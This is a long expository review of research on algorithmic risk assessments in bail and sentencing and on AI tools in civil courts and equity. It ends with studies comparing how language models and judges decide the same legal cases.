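A judge can mistakenly demand cash from someone who would have behaved without paying it, or give a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves. The selective labels problem prevents researchers from counting the first kind of mistake, but randomisation lets them work out how the number differs between the groups. Suppose that each group has 100 people, and that judges give 75 of them a signature bond. Of those 75, 60 behave in the group without the report and 63 in the group with it, so the number who misbehave falls from 15 to 12. Because people were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number who would behave on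 a signature bond. If three more of them got one with the report, three fewer paid or went to jail unnecessarily. The report would have prevented three mistakes of each kind.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no such improvement. The differences in mistakes were small and not statistically significant for missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests, and the results were similar for men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large benefit is unlikely.

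The researchers also compared the judges with the tool alone. The tool decided no cases in the trial, so they could only calculate the range within which its error rate must lie. Even at the favourable end of that range, it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did, especially on non-white defendants, and it did not clearly miss fewer people who would misbehave. Anyone who thinks unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.6 times as bad as a missed court date should prefer the judges' decisions. For new violent arrests, the judges' decisions are preferable even if unnecessary cash bail is only about a third as bad as an arrest. Llama 3, an older open language model, was also harsher than the judges when given the same facts.

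The same judge saw the report in some cases and not in others, which could hide part of its effect. A judge who learns from the reports which facts raise the score may apply that lesson in cases without a report. Decisions in the two groups would then differ less than if the cases without reports had gone to a judge who had never seen one.

### Why the tool won in one city and lost in Dane County

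The tool did better than most judges in the mid-Atlantic city but worse than the judges in Dane County. Much of this apparent conflict comes from the studies' different cutoffs. Angelova and colleagues matched the tool's release rate to each judge's. Ben-Michael and colleagues kept the county's cutoff, at which the tool recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for the judges.

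A harsher cutoff produces more unnecessary bail even if the forecasts behind it are just as good. Suppose 25 of 100 defendants would be arrested again if released. A judge requires cash bail from 25 people, 10 of whom would have been arrested, so 15 face it unnecessarily. A tool recommends it for 36 people, 14 of whom would have been arrested, so 22 would face it unnecessarily. About 40 per cent of each group would have been arrested, so the judge and the tool are equally good at picking out people who would be arrested. The tool still makes 33 mistakes and the judge 30, counting both unnecessary bail and arrests of people released without it. The Dane County result is therefore good evidence against letting the county's recommendations decide cases, but weak evidence that judges rank defendants better than the scores do.

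The studies also involved different tools. Officials in the mid-Atlantic city had built theirs from local data and updated it several times, while the Public Safety Assessment is a national product. Judges have less to gain from overriding a tool that fits the local population well, which may explain part of the difference in results, although neither study tested this.

The results from Kentucky and Dane County seem to conflict on how far advice changes decisions because the advice ran in different directions. Every recommendation in Kentucky was for leniency, so every judge who followed one added to the overall shift towards leniency. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail for some defendants and a signature bond for others. When it recommended cash bail, judges demanded it from 52 per cent of defendants with the report and 43 per cent without it. When it recommended a signature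 bond, judges demanded cash bail from 11 per cent with the report and 15 per cent without it. These raw differences are partly due to chance, but they roughly cancel out, which is why the overall use of cash bail stayed the same.

Decisions can also change without improving. If a report changes six decisions in 100, and three of the changes prevent a mistake while three cause one, the court makes as many mistakes as before. Something like this could have happened in Dane County. In Kentucky the legislature wanted fewer people in jail, and a policy can achieve that without making anyone's forecasts more accurate.

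### Whether these results rule out automation bias

Judges in all three places often departed from the recommendations, so they did not generally obey the tool. But a judge who overrode it in many cases could still have shown automation bias by accepting its advice unchecked in others.

Frequent agreement with a tool does not prove automation bias either. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city followed the recommendation in 82 per cent of cases, but the Dane County judges matched the tool 70 per cent of the time without seeing it, and seeing it raised agreement by less than 6 percentage points.

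The best evidence against automation bias also comes from Dane County. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at people who would have behaved but for whom the tool recommended cash bail. If judges had been accepting bad advice, seeing the report should have made them less likely to give these people a signature bond. The study found no significant change, but the group is small, so a modest bias could have gone unnoticed.

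Some of the Kentucky results point the other way. At the cutoff between low and moderate risk, a one-point difference in score changed the label and little else, and the state's recommendation was the same on both sides. Yet judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to release people labelled "low" risk. Judges could not see the scores, so relying on the label was not unreasonable, but the gap suggests that many of them used the label in place of the facts they had heard on the phone.

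Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have done better to accept the tool's ranking without question, so more automation bias might have reduced misconduct by defendants there. But accepting the ranking would have done harm in the better judges' cases, and in any case where the report contained a serious warning that the score left out.

A direct test needs recommendations that are wrong for reasons unrelated to the case. No court would give judges false advice on purpose, but clerical errors sometimes produce it. Albright describes a 2012 study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Piehl of cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence recommended by the guidelines. Errors that made the recommendation too high or too low affected the sentence that the judge imposed. People worked out these recommendations by hand, without a risk tool, but the judges were sentencing real offenders,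 and the errors gave them no good reason to change the sentence.

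## What judges say about risk scores, and how they answer test cases

Court records can show that a recommendation changed judges' decisions, but they seldom show why. In Kentucky, Albright could only infer that judges used recommendations to shield themselves from blame. Other researchers have interviewed and surveyed judges, or given them written cases to sentence. Judges know things about their own aims that no dataset contains, though they may not notice everything that influences them, and may not want to admit what they do notice.

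### Why Pennsylvania judges ignored their tool

Pennsylvania's sentencing tool took effect in July 2020, ten years after the legislature ordered it. As the state's commission had proposed, the sentencing form shows the judge no score or risk category. For defendants at low or high risk, the form is marked "Additional Information", a recommendation that the judge order a presentence report. This background report on the defendant might help identify people who could safely serve their sentence outside prison.

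For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges from five counties, as well as probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two of the judges regularly looked at the tool's recommendation, and neither could remember it ever affecting whether they ordered a report. The commission's figures also show that judges ordered reports at about the same rate before and after the tool was introduced.

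The sample is small, drawn from 86 judges who were invited. But judges who agree to an interview about a risk tool probably know more about it than their colleagues, and some who declined said it was because they knew little about the tool. If the volunteers ignored it, most other judges probably did too.

The judges' most common complaint was that the risk tool was no use to them, because it gave advice about ordering reports and they already had settled habits on that. Some ordered a report in every trial case, some only in serious ones and some almost never. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, because in many counties they contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, so a defendant facing a month in jail might wait there twice as long for it. One judge refused to hold people for eight more weeks "because some computer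 program said so".

Many judges also knew very little about the tool. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check that it existed. All but two had some misconception about it, such as believing it showed them scores. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it. Training may not have helped much anyway, since one judge was taking an online course for judges during the interview with Pruss.

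### Distrust of machines or badly organised courts

Researchers usually attribute people's rejection of algorithms to a lack of confidence in them, or to professionals' fear of losing their skills and being monitored. Pruss heard some of these objections from judges in Pennsylvania. About half of the judges worried that a formula would ignore a defendant's humanity, and one said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But these objections were usually secondary, and often came up only when Pruss probed for them. Most of the judges followed the state's sentencing guidelines, and a small majority supported using risk assessment at some stage of a criminal case. Four strongly advocated other risk tools, but only one of the four regularly consulted this one.

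Pruss therefore puts most of the blame on how the courts and the commission were organised. Each county had its own habits about presentence reports, communication with judges was poor, and the commission had weakened the tool to satisfy its critics. Between 2017 and 2019 the commission received more than 100 public testimonies, nearly all hostile, and responded by removing the most disputed parts of the tool, including the display of the score. This removed information that some judges wanted. One would have preferred the form to show whether the risk was high, moderate or low. Others asked how different sentences affect reoffending, which a risk score does not estimate.

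Using the same words for low and high risk can also harm low-risk defendants, because a judge who knows that the words come from a risk tool may take them as a warning and treat the defendant as dangerous.

This explanation fits Pennsylvania well, but Pruss also argues for abolishing such tools because they are expensive and have shown little benefit. Pruss, who discloses taking part in activism against this kind of technology, designed the interviews with help from two consultants at a campaign group. The interviews alone cannot support the broader argument. Pennsylvania's prompt to order a report is much weaker than Kentucky's advice to release someone, and Kentucky judges did act on that advice.

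### How much Virginia judges said they relied on the score

Virginia's judges had used their tool for about 15 years when Garrett and Monahan surveyed them in the winter of 2017–18. Of the 161 judges who handled felony cases, 85 replied, an unusually high response for a survey of judges. Eight in ten thought that the sentence for a drug or property offence should depend partly on the risk of another crime. About half said they always or almost always considered the tool's result, and another third usually did. In judging risk, about half said they gave the tool and their own experience equal weight, while a third relied mainly on experience. One judge paid the worksheets very little attention and compared using them to going to psychics.

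These answers probably overstate how much the tool mattered, because judges who ignored it had less reason to reply. If none of the 76 judges who didn't reply regularly considered it, only about a quarter of all Virginia judges always or almost always did. The answers are also hard to reconcile with Stevenson and Doleac's finding that, after the first few years, a recommendation for diversion usually made no detectable difference to sentences near the cutoff. Some judges may have exaggerated, but both results could be accurate, since a judge can read the score in every case and still pass the sentence he or she already had in mind.

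Garrett and Monahan also examined sentences from 2016. Judges diverted 42 per cent of the offenders whom the tool rated low risk and 23 per cent of the others. Individual judges diverted between 7 and 85 per cent of low-risk offenders.

Some of that range is due to chance. Judges had about 21 low-risk offenders each on average, so even if they had all followed the same policy, a few would have diverted fewer than 20 per cent and a few more than 65 per cent. The figures for the state's 31 judicial circuits are more reliable, because each circuit had about 110 such cases on average. Circuit rates ranged from 22 to 67 per cent, which is far too wide for chance to explain, so the tool did not lead courts across Virginia to treat low-risk offenders alike.

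Judges in Virginia also received little training on the tool. New judges learned about it from two slides in a 26-slide presentation. Six in ten judges thought that requiring a written reason for refusing to divert a low-risk offender would lead to more diversions, but two-thirds opposed such a rule. Several objected to the extra paperwork.

### A recommendation with nowhere to send people

Seven in ten of the Virginia judges rated local alternatives to prison, such as drug treatment, as less than adequate, and another 5 per cent called them "virtually non-existent". Three-quarters said more alternatives would change how they sentenced. In one judge's area, it took 13 weeks to get a first interview with the mental health service.

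A shortage like this can make judges look resistant to the tool. Suppose two judges each have 100 low-risk offenders and want to send 60 of them to treatment, but one has 60 places and the other has 10. If both lock up everyone they cannot place, their diversion rates will be 60 and 10 per cent, even though they agree about the score. Better training or a more accurate tool would not change the second judge's rate.

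Garrett and Monahan checked the judges' explanation against data on treatment services and found that courts in areas with more mental health and drug treatment imposed more sentences without jail. This supports the explanation, though areas that pay for treatment may also have had more lenient judges to begin with.

However, a lack of programmes cannot explain every refusal. Of the low-risk offenders whom judges diverted, 47 per cent received an alternative sentence that included local jail instead of prison, and only 20 per cent were sent for drug treatment. A judge with no clinic nearby could still have chosen a shorter jail term or ordinary probation. Some judges may have seen no point in putting an addicted offender on probation without treatment, while others may have thought the crime deserved prison.

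### Citing the score when it helps

Bail judges decide within minutes and often know little about the defendant, so they have more use for a score than Pennsylvania's sentencing judges had for their prompt. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges who handled bail in four large American courts and found that they used scores selectively. One judge said that when there was no time to read the file, they could go straight to the number. The same judge claimed to look for the reasons behind a high score, so the checking apparently depended on how busy the court was. The judge came close to admitting automation bias, which was tested for but not found in the Dane County trial.

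Another judge gave the most direct evidence so far that judges use scores to deflect blame. When a victim wanted the defendant locked up, this judge would sometimes cite the score to justify setting bail anyway. Judges in one county talked about a "newspaper rule", which meant trying not to make a decision that would put them in the next day's paper. They feared being blamed for releasing someone who went on to hurt people, and Esthappan found no similar pressure over people jailed needlessly.

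Esthappan concludes that judges mainly use scores to justify harsh decisions. The interviews only partly support this, because the judge who overruled victims used the score to justify leniency. A score seems to help judges defend whichever decision it supports, harsh or lenient. That would fit Kentucky, where every recommendation was for release and judges became more lenient.

Judges also rejected scores because of facts about the case. One judge, who was especially worried about high-capacity magazines, told Esthappan that the tool ignored weapons. Months later, Esthappan watched the same judge jail a low-risk defendant in a case that involved such a magazine. The decision was consistent with the interview and was based on information the tool didn't consider. Because of the selective labels problem, nobody can tell whether it was a good decision.

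Esthappan also cites a national survey by Matthew DeMichele and colleagues, in which 63 per cent of judges often or always agreed with bail scores, while 79 per cent often or always made decisions consistent with them. So at least 16 per cent regularly made decisions consistent with scores they did not regularly agree with. Some may have deferred to the tool or wanted to protect themselves, and others may have reached the same result for their own reasons.

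### Staff who shape the score first

By the time a judge sees a score, other people have already used discretion in producing it. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in bail, only one of them a judge. The study concentrated on Virginia, which has a separate tool for bail. The tool's result depends partly on whether the defendant has a job. One officer counted anyone who worked 20 hours a week as employed, while a colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. Another officer described changing the answers about work and drug use for defendants close to a cutoff, to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes keeping the new answer if it seemed legitimate.

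Officers also worried about blame. One always advised against releasing people charged with rape, whatever the tool recommended, so that any decision to release them would be the judge's. A judge who follows such a report may mistake the officer's caution for a conclusion drawn from the data. Pruss found something similar in Pennsylvania, where presentence reports in one county included the probation officer's own view of the right sentence.

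Researchers have also begun to study people in the courtroom other than judges. *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments* (2025) examines, among other things, how having a defence lawyer at the first hearing affects decisions made with a risk score.

### The same crime with a poorer or richer defendant

An experiment can reveal an influence that judges are unaware of and so cannot report in interviews. For *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), Skeem, Scurich and Monahan randomly gave each of 340 judges with sentencing experience one of four versions of a written drug case. In two versions the defendant was a casual building labourer who had dropped out of high school, and in the other two he was a computer technician with a degree. One version of each pair included a risk assessment. Everything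 else was the same, and the law allowed either probation or custody.

Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* summarizes the study with long extracts and gives the probability that a judge would choose jail or prison.

| | Without a risk assessment | With a risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Richer defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% |

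Judges were more lenient with the poorer man when they had no risk assessment, but more lenient with the richer man when they had one, even though the assessment was identical for both. Skeem and colleagues think this happened because judges may see poverty as a partial excuse when they consider blame, but as a sign of future crime when they consider risk. The assessment may have shifted their attention from blame to risk. Youth can also count in both ways, but here the judges themselves brought the defendant's poverty into the decision.

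The explanation is plausible, but the sentences alone cannot confirm it. The researchers had not predicted the reversal, and had tentatively expected wealth to make the same difference with or without an assessment. Roughly 85 judges received each version, so a 15-point change for one defendant is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. The contrast between the two defendants is stronger evidence, because the changes went in opposite directions.

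If courts saw equal numbers of both kinds of defendant, the overall rate of custody would have been about 53 per cent with or without the assessment, so counting only how many people went to prison would have shown no effect. Virginia's records show a similar pattern. Overall incarceration changed little, but sentencing shifted against young defendants, though the shift was much smaller than in the experiment.

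Skeem and colleagues accept that their experiment may exaggerate the effect. They chose a borderline case, where a defendant's background can matter most, and a medium-risk defendant, so the result may not hold for low-risk people or for other crimes. A judge in a real hearing also sees the defendant, hears from lawyers and reads a fuller file, all of which could weaken the influence of a few lines about work and education. But the experiment also leaves out the pressure Esthappan's judges described, because nobody can blame a judge for the sentence in an imaginary case.

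Research on real decisions is more reassuring about disparities in general. Few of the articles that Lawson and colleagues reviewed found that a tool had harmed one group more than another, and only one of those earned a strong rating for quality. But most of the tools in the review were for bail, where blame is not supposed to count. If Skeem and colleagues are right about the cause, the reversal should be more likely at sentencing, where judges must weigh blame and risk together.

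## Fairness in civil disputes: the arguments on each side

In most civil cases, the judge applies the law to a debt, a lease or a broken promise, and does not need to predict whether a party will commit a crime. Sometimes the lawful result is plainly unjust. The traditional remedy is equity, meaning fairness to the particular case, which relies on judicial discretion. The main worry about algorithmic tools in civil courts is therefore that they will help judges with ordinary disputes but make them less willing to recognise an exception.

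### Where equity comes from

Aristotle, in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, argued that even a good law sometimes needs correcting. Laws have to be general, but no general statement about human affairs is true every time, so lawmakers settle for what holds in most cases. When the general wording doesn't fit a case, it is right to decide it as the lawmakers would have if they had known about it. Aristotle compared this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to follow the shape of the stone. On this account, equity allows judges to fill in what a law leaves out, but not to set aside laws they dislike.

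England gave this work to a separate court. By the thirteenth century, anyone suing in the ordinary royal courts had to fit the claim into one of a limited number of set forms, and people whose claims fitted none of them could only petition the king. The king's council passed these petitions to the Lord Chancellor, and by the fourteenth century his office was working as a court, the Court of Chancery. In the Earl of Oxford's case in 1615, the Lord Chancellor defended the court by arguing, much as Aristotle had, that people's actions are too varied for any general law to suit every case. The king then ruled that equity would prevail wherever it conflicted with the ordinary law.

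Critics complained that nobody could predict what a chancellor's conscience would require. In remarks headed *Equity*, the seventeenth-century lawyer John Selden compared relying on that conscience to using the Chancellor's foot as the unit of length: "One Chancellor has a long Foot, another a short Foot". Chancellors gradually met this complaint by following earlier decisions, and in 1818 Lord Eldon wrote that nothing would pain him more on leaving office than to have deserved such criticism. By the time England merged its courts in the 1870s, equity had detailed rules of its own, so judges had narrowed their discretion for the sake of consistency long before algorithmic tools were available.

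### Where judges still use it

The best-known remedy that Chancery developed is the injunction, which orders someone to do something or to stop doing it. A judge grants one when money would not repair the harm, for example when a neighbour is about to cut down a 200-year-old tree. Courts can also relieve someone from forfeiture, meaning the loss of a valuable right over a fairly minor breach, and can undo an unconscionable bargain, in which one party exploited the other's serious weakness. Modern statutes give judges similar discretion in other areas. In many countries, judges divide a separating couple's property according to what is fair in the circumstances, and they may excuse a missed court deadline or reopen a judgment against someone who never received the papers.

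Equity is different from equal treatment of the parties. Suppose a tenant without a lawyer files her defence two days late. Equal treatment means the court holds her to the same deadline as the landlord, and excuses her if it would have excused the landlord in the same position. Equity concerns whether it is fair for her to lose the whole case over a two-day delay. A tool that led every judge to reject late papers would improve equal treatment, because everyone who was late would lose, but it would make some results less fair.

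### Consistency, cost and delay

Selden's complaint, which Frankel later made about sentencing, is still one of the best arguments for algorithmic tools. With a tool that showed how other judges had decided similar cases, judges could see when their own decisions were out of line.

Cost may matter even more. Niall (2025), chief justice of the state of Victoria, writes in *AI and the Judicial System* that the usual complaints about Australian courts are that they are slow, expensive and out of reach for some people, and that costs can seem out of proportion to the value of a claim. Suppose a customer owes a decorator $1,500, and a lawyer would charge $2,000 that the decorator can't recover. Suing would leave the decorator $500 worse off even if the claim were certain to succeed, so the customer keeps the money, and the careful individual hearing that defenders of discretion want to protect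 never takes place. If a tool cut the cost to $200, the decorator would come out $1,300 ahead. Without such tools, many small claims would probably never be decided.

According to Gentile (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*, the "smart courts" that China introduced for small civil claims in 2019 have reportedly helped to clear a backlog. But Gentile argues that efficiency alone won't solve courts' problems, because their authority also depends on people being able to take part in decisions and contest them.

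Tools can also help people without lawyers judge how strong their claims are. A tenant who knows how often courts order landlords to return deposits in cases like hers can better decide whether to refuse a poor offer or drop a hopeless claim. Benjamin Alarie, a law professor who also runs a legal AI company, argues in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *From legal scarcity to legal abundance* (2026) that AI could end the shortage of legal help. *Superjustice*, Alarie's book with Samuel Becher, starts from the idea that justice delayed is justice denied, according to Legal Theory Blog's description in *Legal Theory Bookworm* (2026). Delay can defeat a good claim. An injunction is useless once the neighbour has felled the tree, and a small firm may close while it waits two years for a payment.

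Cheaper legal action may have a drawback, however. Legal Theory Blog's *Feldman on Superjustice by Becher & Alarie* (2026) summarises a review in which Yuval Feldman agrees with the book about access to justice. But he points out that much of social life depends on people not insisting on their rights, and that they hold back partly because going to law is expensive. A landlord who would once have let a late notice pass may enforce the deadline if a program can do it for nothing. Aristotle described an equitable person as someone who tends to take less than the law allows, and cheap enforcement could make that restraint rarer. But high costs are a poor way to encourage it, since they also stop people like the decorator from pursuing good claims.

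### Typical cases and unusual ones

A tool trained on past decisions has the weakness that Aristotle saw in general laws, which is that they are right only for the most part. Niall makes a similar objection, saying that AI reverts to the average. That is slightly misleading, because a good model doesn't predict the same result for everybody, but like a risk score, it can go wrong when the fact that should decide the case is rare or missing from the records. Suppose a court's records contain 5,000 late payments, and in only three of them had a bank frozen the debtor's account by mistake. When a fourth such debtor appears, a tool that compares outcomes has only three similar cases to learn from. A language model might do better because it can also draw on what it has learned about banks and mistakes in general. Researchers have begun to test how much weight such models give to fairness.

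Some cases are difficult even when the record is complete. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) describes a paper on cases that existing information cannot settle. Lawmakers may not have foreseen the facts, or a standard may be too imprecise to decide the case even when the parties agree on what happened. The judge may also have to weigh things that have no common measure, such as a child's attachment to the family home and a parent's need to sell it. That choice is about values, so it cannot be settled by past results. This is a good reason for a person to take responsibility for the decision, though it doesn't show that judges usually choose well.

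Supporters of tools can reply that software could help equity by finding exceptional cases. A tool that found few similar cases could display a warning, and the judge could then spend an hour on that case and ten minutes on a routine one. Coan and Surden (2025) suggest in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* that language models might help sort American constitutional cases into easy and hard ones. This would not work if the unusual fact is missing from the file. A person without a lawyer may leave out a week in hospital, not realising that it matters, and the tool would then treat the case as routine.

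### How past decisions feed into new ones

Judges who see past results may repeat them, and their decisions then join the record that later judges see. This could make the law change too slowly or stop changing. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor quoted in UNSW's *AI Insider* (2026), gives the example of *Mabo*, the 1992 case in which Australia's highest court first recognised Indigenous people's traditional title to land. A system that followed earlier decisions could have produced a judgment that was correct under the old law and left that law unchanged.

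How much a tool slows change in the law depends partly on how it uses its records. Suppose courts have excused 10 per cent of late tenants in each of the past ten years, but business habits have changed, and judges looking at the cases afresh would now excuse 30 per cent. Suppose also that each judge gives equal weight to this fresh view and to the rate the tool reports, and that the number of cases is the same every year. The share of tenants excused would then change as follows.

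| Year | Tool reports last year's rate | Tool reports the average of all years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 25% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 28.8% | 21.2% |
| 10 | 30% | 22.7% |

A tool that averages all its records would still keep the rate well below 30 per cent after ten years. If judges simply followed either tool, the rate would stay at 10 per cent permanently.

Precedent also slows change, but unlike a tool's percentage, it comes with reasons, so a later judge can consider whether they still hold. A higher court can also overturn a settled pattern, but only if somebody still brings a case. That becomes less likely if a tool predicts that all novel claims will fail.

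### Better tools for richer parties

Coan and Surden warn that free language models tend to be less capable than the most advanced ones, and that people often don't know which kind they are using. A landlord with 500 flats could pay for the better model and give it the records of every earlier dispute, while a tenant might use a free chatbot and have only their own lease to give it.

The fair comparison, though, is with courts as they are now, where the landlord may have a lawyer while the tenant has none. If a free tool gives the tenant sound advice, the gap between them may shrink even though the landlord has a better tool. The court could narrow the gap further by offering both sides the same tool, but the tenant still wouldn't have the landlord's records.

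### Whether a tool removes the judge's choices

Coan and Surden argue that language models cannot fulfil some lawyers' long-held hope for a machine that applies the law without human bias. They propose a "law of conservation of judgment", under which a choice about values that disappears from one stage of a decision reappears at another, such as the choice of model or the wording of the question.

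To illustrate this, they asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two leading models of early 2024, about two US Supreme Court disputes, one over abortion and the other over race-conscious university admissions. They used four prompts for each dispute. One named no method of interpretation, and another told the model to follow the approach of two well-known liberal judges. The other two asked for originalism, which means reading the Constitution as the public understood it when it was adopted. One of these was brief, while the other explained at length that the original meaning is often unclear.

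The two models agreed on all eight questions, but their answers changed with the instructions. When the prompt named no method, both followed existing precedent, which supports the worry about slow change. On abortion, both rejected the precedent when given the brief request for originalism but kept it when given the longer one. A judge could therefore have obtained either answer while sincerely claiming to use originalism.

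The choice of model can also affect the answer. Coan and Surden (2024), in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, describe asking ChatGPT and Claude whether the constitutional ban on lodging soldiers in private homes also stops a state governor from moving in. ChatGPT answered no because a governor is not a soldier, while Claude answered yes because the ban protects homes from the government.

These demonstrations were small, and constitutional cases leave unusual room for disagreement, but the argument also applies to equity. In a dispute over a tenant's notice, a judge could ask a model whether the notice was late, whether ending the lease would be fair, or how most courts have ruled. The answers to the first and third questions might favour the landlord, while the answer to the second might favour the tenant.

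Still, "conservation" is misleading if it suggests that judges keep as much choice as before. Coan and Surden call the analogy rough and accept that judgement can pass from one decision-maker to another. If a court adopts one model with one fixed question, some choices pass from judges to the people who set up the system, much as happened with Kentucky's bail cutoff. Judges may become more consistent, but the people who now make those choices never hear the parties.

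### A hearing before someone who can be persuaded

A party to a civil case has a right to put arguments to an impartial judge before the case is decided. That right is worth little unless a good argument can change the result. A simple scoring tool doesn't meet this condition, because an argument that isn't among its inputs can't affect the score.

Language models do respond to arguments, but Coan and Surden found that the two they tested did so too readily. Both models reversed their answers in all eight cases when given standard counterarguments. A judge who always sides with the last speaker treats the parties little more fairly than one who ignores their arguments. The test was hard on the models, because it gave them one side's arguments and told them to rewrite the decision, and Coan and Surden acknowledge that including both parties' briefs would have made it more robust.

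Other objections concern who makes the decision. Bennett Moses argues that a judge is subject to the law and could in principle be prosecuted, whereas jailing an AI system would be meaningless. Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026) describes an article in which Nathalie Smuha argues that good judging takes certain human virtues as well as knowledge of the law. These are mainly arguments against replacing judges, but they also apply to a decision-support tool if the judge stops deciding in practice. Niall thinks that could happen when a tool drafts the whole judgment, because many judges work out their reasoning by writing.

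Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue that even an accurate tool would have no right to decide. They discuss judges who use language models to find the ordinary meaning of legal words. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), a dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, the American judge Kevin Newsom suggested that models could help with such questions. Pruss and Allen reply that even if a model could report exactly what most people would say, a judge who simply adopted its answer would be deciding by opinion poll. Like tossing a coin, this would keep the judge's biases out of the result but would not fulfil the judge's duty to decide the case.

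The same reasoning applies to equity. If most judges would refuse to help a tenant who was late, that is a fact about judges, and the tenant should get a reason that concerns her own lease. The objection is weaker when a judge treats the model's output as one piece of evidence, which is all that Newsom proposed. Juries decide some civil cases, so the problem cannot be that ordinary people's opinions decide the case. But jurors hear the evidence first, unlike the people whose views a model imitates.

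### A lease renewed one day late

Suppose Rosa runs a bakery in New York under a ten-year lease. She can renew it for another five years if her written notice reaches the landlord by 30 June. She has always meant to stay, and last year she spent $80,000 on ovens that she cannot move. On 28 June she goes into hospital for emergency surgery, and the notice arrives on 1 July. The landlord has not promised the shop to anyone else but could now get a higher rent.

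Under a strict rule, Rosa loses because the notice was late, and no other fact counts. The landlord knows on 1 July that the shop is available, the dispute costs little to settle, and every late tenant is treated equally. But the rule treats Rosa the same as a tenant who delayed to see whether rents would fall.

New York courts start from that rule but allow exceptions. The state's highest court restated the test in *Baygold Associates, Inc. v Congregation Yetev Lev of Monsey, Inc* (Pigott, 2012). A judge can excuse a commercial tenant's late renewal if the delay came from inadvertence, negligence or an honest mistake, if the tenant would otherwise suffer a forfeiture, and if the delay does not prejudice the landlord. In the property trade press, NYREJ's *Question of the Month* explains that a forfeiture results when a tenant would lose substantial improvements it made in anticipation of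 renewing. Baygold, a tenant that no longer occupied its property, lost its case. Rosa probably meets all three conditions. The ovens may help her more than the surgery does, because a tenant can qualify even if the delay was careless.

A judge who is free to relieve Rosa might still refuse. In *J. N. A. Realty Corp. v. Cross Bay Chelsea, Inc*, the 1977 dispute that produced the test, Wachtler records that the trial judge sided with the tenant and one appeal court agreed, but the next appeal court reversed the decision. Judges still disagreed once they had the test. In a later case published by New York Courts, a tenant won at trial and then lost two appeals. Rosa's lawyer couldn't promise her a win, and the hearing might cost thousands of dollars.

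Suppose a judge sees from a tool's output that 90 per cent of tenants who renewed late have lost their cases. The figure may be correct, but it covers tenants in very different positions. The invented numbers below show how it could arise.

| Past late renewals | Tenant won | Tenant lost |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant met all three conditions | 9 | 6 |
| Tenant failed at least one condition | 1 | 84 |
| All tenants | 10 | 90 |

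Most of the losing tenants had a much weaker case than Rosa's. Of the 15 who met all three conditions, 9 won, so the relevant success rate is 60 per cent. The records may also omit some of the strongest claims, because a landlord who expects to lose will often accept the late notice.

A careful judge could use the 90 per cent figure well by finding out why so many tenants lose. If most had made no improvements, or had let the landlord promise the property to someone else, the judge could see why Rosa's case is different. But a judge with a long list of cases may take the figure as a sign that relief is exceptional and refuse it to Rosa. She would then lose for much the same reason as under the strict rule, even though the law allows an exception for tenants like her. The 60 per cent figure would be less misleading, but six tenants who met the conditions still lost, and the judge would need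 to know why before relying on those decisions.

The figure could also do harm before the case reaches a judge. If Rosa has no lawyer and reads on her phone that 90 per cent of late tenants lose, she may give up the shop without contesting the case. No judge would then hear about the ovens, and the court would have no record of her claim.

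## Language models and judges compared on the same cases

Whether Rosa keeps her bakery depends on how much weight a judge gives to fairness once the law allows an exception. Researchers have tested how much weight language models give it by having models and people decide the same invented cases. They wanted to know whether the models show formalism, which means deciding by the legal rule alone, regardless of whether the result is just. In nearly all of these experiments the models worked without a judge, so the results show what advice a judge might get, but not how the judge would use it.

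### A car crash and two possible laws

In 2017 and 2018 Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann, two American law professors, gave 61 federal judges an ordinary accident case. Beatrice Parker was severely injured in a car her friend was driving, and a court had already valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. The judges only had to choose between Kansas law, which then capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which had no cap.

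Klerman and Spamann varied three things. Some judges sat in Wyoming, where a rule requires the court to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The others sat in South Dakota, where a standard calls for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both friends lived at the time. They also varied which state was the scene of the accident and which was the friends' home, and whether Parker or the driver was more sympathetic. Each judge had 50 minutes to read the file and decide.

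In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same file to OpenAI's GPT-5, running each of the file's eight versions 25 times. GPT-5 reached the answer the designers had marked as legally correct in all 200 runs, while the judges reached it 52 per cent of the time. Sympathy for one side or the other had no clear effect on GPT-5 or the judges.

| Law the judge had to apply | Designated answer | Judges who reached it | GPT-5 runs that reached it |
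|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, accident in Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Rule, accident in Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Standard, both lived in Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| Standard, both lived in Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

The 52 per cent figure mostly reflects how judges applied the standard, because 48 of the 61 were given it. Ten of the 13 judges given the rule reached the designated answer, compared with 22 of the 48 given the standard. The rule group is too small for a firm comparison, but the result fits the usual view that rules constrain judges more than standards do.

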